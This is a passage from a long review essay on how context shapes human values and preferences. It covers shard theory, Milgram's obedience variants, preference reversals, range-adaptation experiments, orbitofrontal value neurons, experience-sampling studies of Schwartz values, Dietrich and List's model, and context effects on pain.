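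Pope and Turner's second case is obedience. In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked volunteers to act as teachers in what they believed was a study of learning. An experimenter told them to give another person, the learner, increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor. Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, and Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, bring the results together. Some of the differences are enormous:

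| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another teacher presses the switch while the volunteer reads the questions | 92.5% |
| Standard version, with the learner crying out in the next room | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Volunteer holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 30% |
| Experimenter leaves and can only be phoned | 22.5% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 15% |
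| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 10% |
| Volunteer chooses the level of each shock | 2.5% |

Pope and Turner suggest that people learn to obey and cooperate through years of reward from parents and teachers, and that an authority figure running an official-looking procedure activates what they learned. On this view, concern for the victim would grow mainly from face-to-face contact. This fits the table quite well, since obedience fell as the learner came closer and when the experimenter left the room. Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 of the versions, with 740 volunteers, and found eight factors that influenced whether people gave the maximum shock, including their distance from the learner and from the experimenter.

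The smaller differences deserve less weight. The rate was 47.5% when the study moved from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport, a drop psychologists often attribute to the loss of Yale's prestige. But two versions at Yale that differed only in their actors had rates of 65% and 50%, and the setting was not among the eight factors.

The larger differences show that context matters a great deal, but most explanations of Milgram's results predict that. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* lists several, including a social norm against openly defying authority, the volunteers' complete surprise at the situation, and the tendency to continue something already started. Pope and Turner don't claim they could have predicted the rates. Context also doesn't explain why 15 of the 40 volunteers stopped in the standard version. Shard theory attributes their refusal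 to different histories of reward, but nobody measured those histories.

More recent experiments suggest that being ordered to hurt someone weakens the competing value, concern for the victim. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeyed an order to give someone real shocks, 21 of them out of concern for others. Volunteers who followed orders also showed less empathy for the victim's pain, and less guilt, than when they were free to choose. If obedience had outweighed their concern without weakening it, we would expect their empathy to be unchanged.

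The third case is a shopper who takes a longer route through the supermarket to avoid the sweets aisle. Someone with one fixed utility for sweets and another for health would have no reason to do this, since they could walk down the aisle and buy sweets or not, whichever was better. According to Pope and Turner, seeing the sweets activates a shard that is barely active at the shop entrance. The shopper's concern for health is active at the entrance, and it leads them to choose a route that avoids activating the sweets shard. On AXRP, Pope gives the same explanation for people who hide their Oreos from themselves.

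The detour is good evidence that something about the shopper changes with the situation, but shard theory's explanation may not be the correct one. A person with constant values and unreliable willpower would also do well to avoid the aisle. Choices about money raise a similar difficulty. Many people prefer $500 today to $505 tomorrow, but prefer $505 in 366 days to $500 in 365 days. Pope and Turner suspect that immediate and distant rewards activate different shards, but admit that they can't satisfactorily explain why.

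Pope no longer expects shards with conflicting aims to eventually merge, through bargaining, into one consistent set of preferences. He thinks this would take far too much computation, because the person would have to predict every context they might encounter and work out how much weight each shard should have across all of them.

### Does it predict anything?

Pope and Turner invent a false claim to show that there are limits to what their theory can explain. The claim is that tall sunflowers make people timid and easier to sell things to. They look for past rewards that could have built a shard with this effect, find none, and conclude that it doesn't exist. One reader suggested that sunflowers remind people of calm natural places, where rewards might have built a shard linking nature with timidity. This explanation isn't very convincing, but it's hard to say what in the theory rules it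 out.

They also report that one condition of an experiment with pigeons seems to contradict their theory's explanation of the sunk cost fallacy, the reluctance to abandon a course of action after investing in it. They respond that research on biases is too varied for any theory to fit all of it, and that they may have applied their own theory wrongly. Both may be true, but then no single result can count for much for or against the theory.

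When a reader asked for predictions that could prove the theory wrong, a defender recommended attacking its assumptions, for instance by showing that the brain doesn't do reinforcement learning. The defender added that shards depend sensitively on a person's past rewards, so the theory is compatible with a wide range of values. That makes it very hard to predict the behaviour of an adult whose past is mostly unknown. It should be easier to test the theory by giving people a particular history and observing the effects.

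A few results come close to this. Anderson and colleagues had people search for circles of particular colours, some of which earned them money. Colours that had earned money kept capturing people's attention, more so in people who released more dopamine. Something similar might apply to the marshmallow experiment, in which children can have one marshmallow now or two if they wait. Children who have found adults reliable should wait longer, because their waiting has been rewarded before. Both are predictions of what people will do based on what has happened to them. But ordinary theories of conditioning make the same predictions, and the marshmallow prediction also follows from the simple idea that children who trust a promise act on it.

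A more distinctive prediction is that a desire can persist after its reward disappears. One reader sympathetic to the theory imagines someone who no longer likes cake because surgery has changed their mouth. If their cake shard simply reflects past experience, they will still crave cake when they see it, until enough disappointing slices have weakened the shard. A system that kept an up-to-date prediction of reward could lose interest immediately. People do sometimes persist with old habits like this, but the salt-deprived rats abandoned theirs and went straight to a lever they had learned to avoid.

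Pope discussed the rats on AXRP and accepted that reward within their lifetimes couldn't explain what they did. Like Byrnes, he thinks the brain learns to link inherited signals, such as the taste of salt, to things in its world model, and that inherited circuits can use the link when the body runs short of something like salt. He expects such arrangements where an animal would die before it could learn to meet a need by trial and error. New mothers may be another case, since pregnancy hormones prepare an animal to groom and care for its first litter straight away. This amendment is sensible, but it means a desire can appear in a context where nothing has ever rewarded it.

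### Old ideas and missing ones

One reviewer of the theory accepts that most of Pope and Turner's claims are at least approximately true, but says almost none of these are new. The reviewer finds earlier versions of them in research on the predictive brain and in models of the mind as many interacting agents. The theory's new claims, in the reviewer's view, are mostly confused, including the claim that human values are inaccessible to the genome.

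Shard theory clearly has some overlap with other ideas. The economist Bernheim, for example, argues that people work out what they prefer only when they have to choose, and that the weight they give to each part of their experience may depend on context. Another reader asks what shards add to the idea of a value network like AlphaGo's, which also learns to respond differently to different positions.

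Some of shard theory is not new, but the older parts are probably its best supported. Its most distinctive claim is that learning attaches values to things in the world, like juice, and only rarely to reward. This separates it from a simple picture in which people learn to predict reward and then pursue it. But so far the claim is supported mainly by the argument about credit assignment and the observation that most people don't want a wire that stimulates their brain's reward system directly.

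A critic with a background in cognitive science objects that reward learning is only one of the ways people learn. Bright objects and past rewards can capture people's attention, but people can also direct it according to their goals. Someone on a diet might reach for a juice box, remember the diet and choose water, then recall reading that strict diets are bad for mental health and take the juice after all. The critic also thinks most of the concepts behind people's long-term plans come from what others have told or shown them.

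Pope gave a partial answer in his interview. The context that activates a shard can include a person's own thoughts, so noticing a rude thought might activate a shard that pushes them towards politer ones. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, offered himself as a difficult case, because he is vegan and turns down meat on principle, not because of its taste. Pope replied that Filan was unusual, and suggested that people learn to prefer symmetry in their beliefs, which can lead them to extend their moral concern to animals. Perhaps they do, but he didn't explain which rewards would teach them this preference. If any thought can serve as a context, it is also difficult to think of behaviour that wouldn't fit the theory.

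One contributor to the later LessWrong discussion concludes that shard theory describes animals better than adult humans. Reflection might gradually make a person more coherent, until one goal or group of goals dominates the rest. Pope and Turner mostly leave this question open in their original account. They say they have not covered moral philosophy, imitation or the absorption of values from a culture. They also leave out learned reinforcers, which are things that become rewarding because they have regularly come before a reward. For example, if a dog trainer makes a sound before each treat, the dog eventually finds the sound itself rewarding.

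These are large omissions. Pope and Turner themselves give the example of a person who sends a drunken text message and is embarrassed about it later. The embarrassment seems to act as a punishment, but text messages didn't exist when the human brain evolved, and Pope and Turner admit that they don't really understand where the punishment comes from. When someone asked how simple rewards could produce romantic jealousy, the reply began "I don't know."

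### When the caregiver leaves

If a child behaves well because a parent praises them, the behaviour should fade once the parent is no longer there. It often doesn't, and *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) uses a simulation to try to explain why.

Their simulated learner moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and one green square. Each step forward lowers its reward by 0.045, and a simulated caregiver adds 0.4 when it reaches the green square. Ignoring a small discount for delay, a four-step route therefore yields a total reward of 0.22 while the caregiver is present and -0.18 afterward. When the caregiver left after 6,000 rounds, an ordinary reinforcement learner that had been doing well soon stopped reaching the green square at all.

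Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave another learner an extra neural network. While the caregiver was present, this network learned to predict how much the caregiver would reward each action in each situation. Afterwards its predictions took the place of the missing reward. The learner's total reward was

$$U = R_e + P\,R_s + (1-P)\,R_i$$

where $R_e$ is the cost of moving, $R_s$ is the caregiver's reward and $R_i$ is the internal prediction. $P$ is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. This learner kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

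The learner with the internal network could also cope with new situations. After training with a single obstacle, it kept improving on its own in grids with five, and did about as well as a learner still receiving the caregiver's real rewards. In another version, the caregiver gave a reward when a second player reached the green square, which was possible only if the learner moved a boulder. After the caregiver left, the learner with the internal network continued to help, while the ordinary one stopped.

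The process can also go wrong. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on only a twelfth of the data, the learner reached the goal less and less often after the caregiver left, even though its internal reward rose. It had learned to move in loops that its own network rated highly. They also point out that a caregiver who praises the learner for moving the boulder, instead of for the other player's success, will teach it that moving boulders is the goal. In this way, an instrumental value in one generation could become a ground-level value, wanted for its own sake, in the next.

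This fills part of the gap that Pope and Turner left, but not quite as their theory would suggest. In the juice story, a shard keeps its influence because past rewards have strengthened it. In the simulation, past rewards weren't enough, and the behaviour lasted only when the learner had an internal substitute for the reward. The ordinary learner had no world model to plan with, so its failure isn't a fair test of shard theory, but it does suggest that learned reinforcers matter. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also assume from the start that the learner finds social approval rewarding, and they have no data from children.

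### What stays the same

In shard theory, the parts of a person that stay constant are mostly the inherited reward circuits, apart from developmental changes such as puberty, and the processes by which the brain predicts and learns from reward. Everything Pope and Turner call a value comes from experience. The environment affects which shards form, how strong they become and when they are active. No shard has to be present in everyone or last a lifetime.

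This doesn't prevent people from sharing broad values. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a way to build AI agents using Schwartz's ten basic values. The list stays the same, while the situation and the agent's memories determine how active each value is. The design shows that context can have a strong influence even when the set of values is fixed, though it is a design for software and provides no evidence about the brain.

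Pope expects human values to be fairly robust. On AXRP he points to blind people, as Turner does, and to people who have lived since infancy with only one hemisphere of the brain. He thinks both groups have much the same values as everyone else, but cites no studies that compare their values directly. If he is right, different experiences can lead to similar broad values, while the details depend heavily on each person's history.

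Shards may also help preserve themselves. Someone who cares about their family will usually make plans that keep them close to their family, which brings more of the same rewards, and would refuse a pill that made them stop caring. This could make a value very stable within one life, even though a different childhood would never have produced it. This self-preservation doesn't protect every value, because shards can oppose one another. For example, many people who are afraid of spiders would happily take a pill that removed the fear.

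## How a situation changes what a person wants at the moment of choice

Even when a person's values are well established, the way a choice is presented can affect what they want. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), using pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average payoff of $3.94.

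Participants first chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each of several pairs. Later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play each one. Someone who prefers one bet to another should ask at least as much for it. Yet 127 of the 173 participants (73%) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Participants who chose the long shot asked more for the safe bet much less often, so carelessness alone can't explain the result.

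Preferences like these could cost a person money. Suppose someone prefers the safe bet to the long shot but values the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. A trader could sell them the long shot for $6, swap it for the safe bet, and then buy the safe bet back for $4. The person would end up with no bet and $2 less.

A common explanation is that people focus on the dollar amounts when they price a bet in dollars, which favours the long shot, but give more weight to the chance of winning when they choose between two bets. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct their preferences on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. If that is right, neither the price nor the choice shows a preference the person already had.

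Economists were sceptical at first. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the result by paying people according to their answers and ruling out several kinds of confusion, but the reversals persisted. Plott later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, that people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and real stakes to find out what they are, and that their early answers are largely impulsive. In support, James Cox and Grether found in 1996 that reversals mostly faded when people bid for the bets repeatedly in an auction.

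But practice might also create a preference. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found in 2003 that when people bid for bets in repeated auctions, their bids tended to move towards the prices they had seen in earlier rounds. If practice only revealed what a bet was worth to someone, their final valuation shouldn't depend on those prices. Plott's hypothesis is most plausible for things people buy often, such as coffee, and less plausible for choices few people get to practise, such as choosing a career.

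### Judging an option by its old competitors

Context can also affect how people learn what something is worth, with consequences that appear only later. In the simplest models of reinforcement learning, a person keeps a running estimate of each option's payoff. In a range adaptation model, they first rescale each payoff according to the best and worst outcomes available in that setting. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* gives a formula of this kind:

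$$\text{encoded value} = \frac{V - V_{\min}}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}$$

Here $V$ is the payoff, and $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest payoffs in the setting. The best outcome gets a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0, whether the stakes are pennies or thousands of pounds.

Adjusting to the range of available rewards helps the brain tell similar rewards apart. A neuron can fire only so fast, so if it had to represent every possible reward on a single scale, small differences would disappear. *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys* compares this adjustment with the senses, where neurons adapt their sensitivity to the range of signals around them.

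The disadvantage appears when options from different settings meet. Suppose someone learns about an option worth 10 points where payoffs run from 0 to 10, and about one worth 50 points where they run from 50 to 100. The encoded values are

$$\frac{10-0}{10-0}=1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{50-50}{100-50}=0$$

so the person will later prefer 10 points to 50.

Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, tested whether people make this kind of mistake. Sixty people learned about eight abstract symbols, which always appeared in the same four pairs. In two pairs they could win money, €1 in one and 10 cents in the other, and in the remaining two they could lose the same amounts. One symbol in each pair had a 75% chance of producing the win or loss, and the other had 25%. Afterwards, participants chose between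 every possible pairing of the symbols, with no feedback.

The better symbol in the 10-cent winning pair was worth 7.5 cents on average, while the worse symbol in the €1 winning pair was worth 25 cents. Yet across the final test, people chose the 7.5-cent symbol 71% of the times it appeared and the 25-cent symbol 41% of the time. They also preferred the 7.5-cent symbol when the two appeared together.

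The better symbol in the 10-cent losing pair cost people 2.5 cents on average, while the worse symbol in the 10-cent winning pair earned them 2.5 cents. Yet people chose the losing symbol more often, 56% of the time compared with 42% for the winning one. Where losses are common, avoiding one seems to count as a success. People can judge pain against its alternatives in a similar way.

The adaptation was only partial. People learned somewhat better when €1 was at stake than when 10 cents was, which they shouldn't do if they rescale every pair completely. The model that best fitted their choices was a mixture:

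$$R = \omega R_{\text{relative}} + (1-\omega) R_{\text{absolute}}$$

The weight $\omega$ runs from 0, for someone who uses only the actual payoff, to 1, for someone who uses only the rescaled one. In the example with 10 and 50 points, one can write the actual payoffs as fractions of 100, giving 0.1 and 0.5:

| Weight on the rescaled payoff | Encoded value of 10 points | Encoded value of 50 points |
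|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The preference reverses once $\omega$ passes about 0.29, so even moderate adaptation can produce the mistake.

Bavard and colleagues also found that the rescaling developed gradually during learning. It was stronger in people who could describe how the task was organised, and when people saw what the symbol they hadn't chosen would have earned them, so it seems to depend partly on what a person notices about their surroundings.

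### Rescaled value or habit?

People might also prefer the 7.5-cent symbol because they are used to choosing it. During learning, they pick the better symbol in each pair much more often than the worse one. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, argue that this tendency to repeat choices, combined with ordinary learning from reward, is enough to explain the results. They ran nine tasks with 351 new participants and reanalysed six earlier data sets, including both of Bavard's 2018 experiments. Their model fitted the choices better than every rescaling model they tried.

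Some of their tasks separate the two explanations. In one, people learned about an option worth about 70 points alongside poorer options worth as little as about 40. In another setting, an option also worth about 70 appeared alongside options worth as little as 10. Simple range adaptation gives both 70-point options a value of 1, so people should have no preference between them. A repetition account predicts that people will prefer whichever one they chose more often, which is likely the one that was easier to recognise as the best.

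The two explanations differ on whether values change. If people rescale payoffs, the context in which they learned about an option has changed how much it is worth to them. If they repeat old choices out of habit, the option might be worth the same to them as before. But Wagner and colleagues found that people also gave higher valuations to options they had chosen more often, so repetition may gradually change what people value as well as what they do. Their result makes it less certain that range adaptation is the cause, but people's preferences still depend just as much on where they learned about the options.

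### The same mistake in eleven countries

Context could affect what people want in the same way in everyone. Anllo, Bavard and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries*, gave a similar task to 561 people in Argentina, Chile, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, Morocco, Russia and the United States. In the crucial test, people chose between a symbol with a 25% chance of 10 points, worth 2.5 on average, and one with a 75% chance of 1 point, worth 0.75. During learning, the first had been the worse symbol in its pair and the second had been the better one in its pair. People chose the more valuable symbol only 33% of the time. The rate was below chance in every country and did not differ significantly between countries.

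A dislike of risk can't explain the mistake with the symbols, because people chose the more valuable gamble about 60% of the time when Anllo and colleagues described the same gambles in numbers. Unlike that mistake, choices between the described gambles differed across countries. On a scale where 1 point felt worth 1, the researchers estimated that 10 points felt worth a median of 2.8 to people in Chile and 6.2 to people in Israel. The similarity in the learning task is more convincing because the same samples could reveal a difference between countries.

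The participants were still a narrow group. Their average age was 24, nearly all had been to university, and each country's sample came from a single city. In the learning task, a few tests for differences between countries were close to significance, so a larger study might find small differences. An earlier version of the paper, *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, called this kind of context-dependence "hardcoded" in its abstract. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) The published abstract says only that it was consistently present across countries, a claim the evidence supports much better.

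Similar effects in other mammals, birds and insects make an inherited mechanism more likely. Whether the cause is such a mechanism or a tendency to repeat past choices, it would be another constant rule with changing inputs, like the one behind hunger. The results therefore support a universal way of forming preferences better than they support universal preferences.

### Neurons that ignore the menu

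Some neurons seem to represent what a thing is worth regardless of what else is on offer. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported this in 2008 in *The Representation of Economic Value in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Invariant for Changes of Menu*. They recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes whose activity is closely related to choices between rewards. During the recordings, monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices, and the pair, drawn from a set of three, changed from one trial to the next.

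Many neurons responded to the value of one particular juice. A neuron that fired at a certain rate for two drops of apple juice, for example, fired at about the same rate whichever other juice was available. The monkeys' choices were also consistent across pairs of juices. If a monkey treats one drop of juice A as equal to two drops of B, and one drop of B as equal to two of C, it should treat one drop of A as equal to four of C. This held approximately, as one would expect if the monkeys compared all three juices on a common scale.

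A 2009 paper by Padoa-Schioppa complicated this finding by showing that the same kinds of neuron adjusted to the range of values available over a whole recording session. Suppose a neuron can add at most 20 spikes a second to its firing rate. It might add 5 spikes per drop in a session where offers run from 0 to 4 drops, but only 2 per drop where they run from 0 to 10. Later work with Katherine Conen found that this adjustment was incomplete, much as it was in Bavard's human participants.

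The two results are compatible because they concern different lengths of time. A neuron's response can be unaffected by the other juice on a given trial, while its scale still adjusts slowly as the typical offers change. As long as the monkey uses a single scale for everything it might choose that day, its preferences stay consistent. Bavard's participants saw each symbol paired with only one other during learning, so they could form a separate scale for each pair, and they had trouble when symbols from different pairs appeared together. The monkeys saw every juice paired with each of the other two, which may be why they didn't make similar mistakes.

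Menu invariance is therefore good evidence that brains don't work out every value afresh from the options in front of them, but much weaker evidence that values stay the same across situations. The monkeys were also choosing between juices they could taste, and a person deciding whether to keep a promise may not rely on anything so simple.

### Which values matter from hour to hour

A person's preferences for bets and juices could vary a lot while their broader values stayed the same. Researchers can study those values in daily life by sending questions to people's phones, a method called experience sampling. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) used this method with 374 people in Poland.

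Seven times a day for a week, participants wrote down what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and whether it had been their own choice. They then rated how important nine of Schwartz's values had been to them during that activity, on a scale from 1 to 4. For example, they rated security by how important it had been to avoid danger, and benevolence by how important it had been to help people they cared about. Participants described 13,873 activities, an average of 37 each.

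Skimina and colleagues distinguish value traits, which are how important something is to a person in general, from value states, which are how important it is at a particular moment. On their account, someone who values benevolence highly is especially responsive to situations that call for kindness, but isn't kind on every occasion. This helps explain how Schwartz can call values trans-situational while also saying that a situation has to activate them.

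Different values tended to matter in different activities. Travelling in a vehicle made up 20.7% of the freely chosen activities in which avoiding danger mattered most, compared with at most 4.1% for any of the other eight values. Preparing for school made up 18.2% of the activities where people most wanted to do better than others. Helping loved ones mattered most often during cooking. Common activities such as working rank highly for many values because people spend so much time on them, but this doesn't easily explain the figure for travel.

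An earlier analysis of the same data, *Testing the Circular Structure and Importance Hierarchy of Value States*, found that people's values ranked in a substantially different order in the moment than in general. The researchers concluded that a value's importance in the moment depends more on the situation than on the person's general ranking. That is plausible, but the averages could also differ because people have few opportunities to act on some values. Most people seldom get the chance to help a stranger, even if they care deeply about it.

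People's general values are somewhat related to what they do. In a separate study of 703 people, Skimina and colleagues compared answers to value questionnaires with how often people had done 209 everyday things in the past year. Most of the correlations were weak, but valuing tradition correlated with praying at 0.34, and valuing independent thought correlated with buying books at 0.32. When they combined the ten activities most closely related to each value, the average correlation was also 0.32, which is probably a little too high because they chose the activities using the same data.

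It would help to know how much of the variation in momentary values comes from differences between people and how much from changes within each person. Researchers measure this with the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between persons}}{\text{variance between persons} + \text{variance within persons}}$$

The ICC would be 1 if each person's score stayed the same all week, and 0 if everyone varied around the same average. According to *Momentary PERMA*, a study of well-being with 160 participants, momentary measures usually have ICCs between 0.2 and 0.5. If momentary values are typical, between 50% and 80% of their variation lies within persons. Some of that would be noise, because people don't use a four-point scale the same way every time.

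Even if much of the variation in what people want occurs within persons rather than between them, this wouldn't show that their values are unstable. Someone who cares about danger every time they drive, and at no other time, has a regular pattern. To distinguish such patterns from random fluctuation, researchers would have to observe the same person in the same kind of situation many times.

### Values that rise and fall together

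Which values go together does seem fairly stable. Schwartz arranges his basic values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones, such as seeking excitement and seeking security, on opposite sides. *Testing the Circular Structure and Importance Hierarchy of Value States* found this arrangement in people's momentary values during activities they had chosen freely, but not during activities imposed by other people or circumstances. *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states* (2021) repeated the week of phone questions up to three times, five to seven weeks apart. The way values varied together within each person stayed much the same and fitted Schwartz's circle reasonably well, with some deviations.

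Experiments in *Changing, priming, and acting on values* (Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, 2009) suggest that making one set of values more important to people also makes compatible values more important and opposing ones less so. Other experiments in the paper used priming, which means bringing an idea to mind before an apparently unrelated task. People primed with achievement solved more puzzles and helped the experimenter less, while priming benevolence had the opposite effects. Many priming results from that period have failed to replicate, so these findings deserve less confidence than the correlations from daily life.

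### Different values for different company

Relationships are situations that people enter repeatedly, often with quite different expectations. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) studied relationships using 79 chat logs from 18 people. Their software split each log into conversations at gaps of more than two hours. A language model then rated how strongly the person showed each of Schwartz's ten values in each conversation, or recorded that there was no evidence either way.

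To test whether the ratings differed by relationship, the researchers set some conversations aside and had a program identify whom the person had been talking to from the ratings alone. Its odds of being right were twice those of random guessing, which for someone with four chat logs would mean being right about 40% of the time instead of 25%. Before seeing any results, participants had also recorded how they thought their values differed between relationships, and their answers agreed with the ratings more often than chance.

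This effect is real but modest, and it concerns the values people express, which may not be the ones that motivate them. Someone might seem more ambitious with their academic adviser because the two talk about work. A better test compares what a person says to different people about the same topic. Koo and colleagues give the example of a woman who defends her own judgement to a colleague but defers to her mother on the same question. Even then, she might want the same things in both conversations and believe that open disagreement would upset only her mother. Koo and colleagues don't treat any of a person's profiles as more authentic than the others.

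### A fixed weighing of changing reasons

In *Where Do Preferences Come From?* (2013) and later papers, the philosophers and social choice theorists Franz Dietrich and Christian List propose that people prefer options because of their properties, such as being fun, cheap or kind. In their account, a person's preferences can change with context because context determines which properties motivate the person, but how the person weighs those properties against one another stays the same.

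Let $M(K)$ be the set of properties that motivate a person in context $K$. They like option $x$ at least as much as option $y$ in that context when

$$\{P \in M(K) : x \text{ has } P\} \;\ge\; \{P \in M(K) : y \text{ has } P\}$$

Each side of the formula is the bundle of motivating properties that one option has. The symbol $\ge$ stands for the person's ranking of such bundles, and it has no $K$ because the ranking is the same in every context.

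A woman is deciding what to do on Saturday. She could go on a climbing trip, which would be fun, or visit her grandmother, which would help her family and save money. For simplicity, each property in this example has a constant weight and she adds up the weights, though the model itself needs only a ranking of bundles of properties. Fun counts for 3, helping family for 4 and saving money for 2.

| Context | Properties that motivate her | Climbing trip | Visit | Choice |
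|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with friends | Fun, saving money | 3 | 2 | Climbing trip |
| On the phone to her father | Fun, helping family | 3 | 4 | Visit |

Her preference reverses although none of the weights has changed. When she is chatting with friends, the fact that a visit would help her family plays no part in her decision. In the model, activation varies across situations but the weighing stays the same. The weighing can still differ between people and change over a person's life.

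Dietrich and List also allow for properties that depend on the available options. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a guest who thinks it rude to take the largest apple in a bowl. She takes the medium apple when the bowl holds a large, a medium and a small one. If the host removes the large apple, she takes the small one. Her preference between the medium and small apples seems to reverse, but in both cases she wants the biggest apple she can take politely. Bavard's results might be described similarly, with being the better of a familiar pair as a property that counts in a symbol's favour.

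This flexibility makes the model difficult to test. If the woman goes climbing one week and visits her grandmother the next, a researcher can always suppose that different properties motivated her. Researchers can test the weighing only if they have evidence of what motivated her apart from the choice itself. In the first context she ranks fun above saving money, and in the second she ranks helping family above fun. If her ranking is fixed and consistent, she must also rank helping family above saving money.

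Suppose on a third occasion only those two properties motivate her, and she can either drive her aunt to the airport, which would help her family, or stay at home, which would save money. The model predicts that she will drive. If she stays at home, no single consistent ranking fits all three choices. A simpler refutation would be if she made opposite choices in two contexts where the same properties motivated her and the options had the same properties.

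Dietrich and List's model also implies that making a new property matter to a person shouldn't change their preference between two options that both lack it. If a reminder about the environment changed people's choice between two equally polluting cars, that would be evidence against the model, unless the reminder had also brought something else to mind. Before people chose, researchers would have to find out what was motivating them, because afterwards people may name whatever justifies their choice.

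In experience-sampling studies, people report that a value matters more or less at different moments, which suggests a further difficulty for the basic model, where a property either motivates a person or doesn't. If family already mattered to her when she was with her friends, and being on the phone to her father simply made it matter more, the context would be changing the weights themselves. One could save the model by dividing "helps family" into several finer properties and letting the context determine how many are active. But if one can always do that after seeing the choice, the fixed weights no longer predict anything.

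## Whether people can want their own pain

The wish not to suffer seems much harder to change than a preference between two bets. But "nobody can want to suffer" could mean several things. People accept suffering for the sake of something else, as when they have a tooth pulled. The more interesting claims are that nobody wants suffering for its own sake, that nobody can decide to want it, and that nothing could make a person stop wanting to avoid it.

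What counts as suffering also matters. Pain researchers distinguish how intense a pain is from how unpleasant it is. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) uses a standard comparison to a radio, in which intensity is like the volume and unpleasantness is like how much the sound bothers you. The two usually go together, but not always. In *Gamma Band Oscillations Reflect Sensory and Affective Dimensions of Pain*, volunteers rated a painful stimulus as more unpleasant after seeing negative pictures than after seeing positive ones (averages of 36.6 and 29.7), but about equally intense.

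Suffering is broader than either. *Psychological, cognitive factors and contextual influences in pain and pain-related suffering* quotes the pain researchers Melzack and Wall, who thought the word "unpleasant" left out the misery, anguish and desperation of some pain. Noe-Steinmüller, Scherbakov and colleagues (2024), in *Defining suffering in pain*, reviewed 111 articles and defined pain-related suffering as a severely negative experience in response to a perceived threat to one's integrity as a self and identity as a person. *Associations of suffering with facets of health and well-being among working adults* adds the condition that a person is suffering only if they want the experience not to be happening. It cites a study in which nearly a fifth of emergency patients with a high level of pain said they were not suffering.

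*The importance of enworlded selfhood for understanding chronic pain-related suffering* notes that the International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an unpleasant experience, which rules out pain that isn't unpleasant. To avoid settling by definition whether people can want pain, it is better to ask separately whether they can want the sensation, the unpleasantness or the suffering.

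### The same heat as a better or worse outcome

In *The importance of context*, Leknes, Berna and colleagues (2013) applied heat to the forearms of 16 healthy volunteers in a brain scanner. They had first found temperatures that each person described as warm, moderately painful and intensely painful, which averaged about 39, 49 and 53 °C.

Each volunteer had two sessions of 24 trials. In one session, a message warned of a warm stimulus. Half the time the warmth came; otherwise, an up arrow appeared with four seconds of moderately painful heat. In the other session, the message warned of intense heat. Half the time the intense heat came; otherwise, a down arrow appeared with the moderate heat. The moderate heat was the same temperature in both sessions, but it was the worse of the two outcomes when the message warned of warmth and the better when it warned of intense heat.

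| Average rating | Moderate heat as the worse outcome | Moderate heat as the better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling about the outcome, from −5 (negative) to +5 (positive) | −0.8 | +2.3 |
| Sensation, from −5 (very painful) to +5 (very pleasant) | −1.2 | +1.1 |
| Pain intensity, rated after the session | 5.3 | 3.4 |

Sixteen people are enough to show a change this large, and the first two differences were both highly significant. The evidence that the heat was pleasant is weaker, and the sample is barely large enough to show it. The sensation ratings in the better-outcome session had a standard deviation of 2.0, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean of about 0 to 2.2. With that spread, perhaps four or five of the volunteers still rated the heat as painful on average.

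Another difficulty is that the scale ran in a single line from "very painful" to "very pleasant", so a volunteer who felt both a burn and relief had to combine them into one mark. Leknes and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that behaviour depends on the total, since a person must eventually either approach something or avoid it. That seems fair, but a volunteer could give a pleasant rating because of the relief, without enjoying the burn.

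Some of the change probably came from the heat hurting less. The volunteers rated it as less intense, and their skin conductance, a measure of arousal, rose less. Two brain regions that usually respond to pain were also less active, though a search of the whole brain found no significant reduction anywhere.

Relief probably explains much of the rest. In an earlier experiment, *Relief as a Reward*, Leknes, Lee and colleagues (2011) warned 18 volunteers of intense pain and then spared them half the time. The volunteers rated their relief at an average of 6.6 on a scale from neutral to intensely pleasant, and those who had felt more dread enjoyed it more. They felt no heat when spared, so all the pleasure came from escaping it. In the 2013 experiment, the arrow and the heat arrived together, so nobody could rate the good news separately from the pain.

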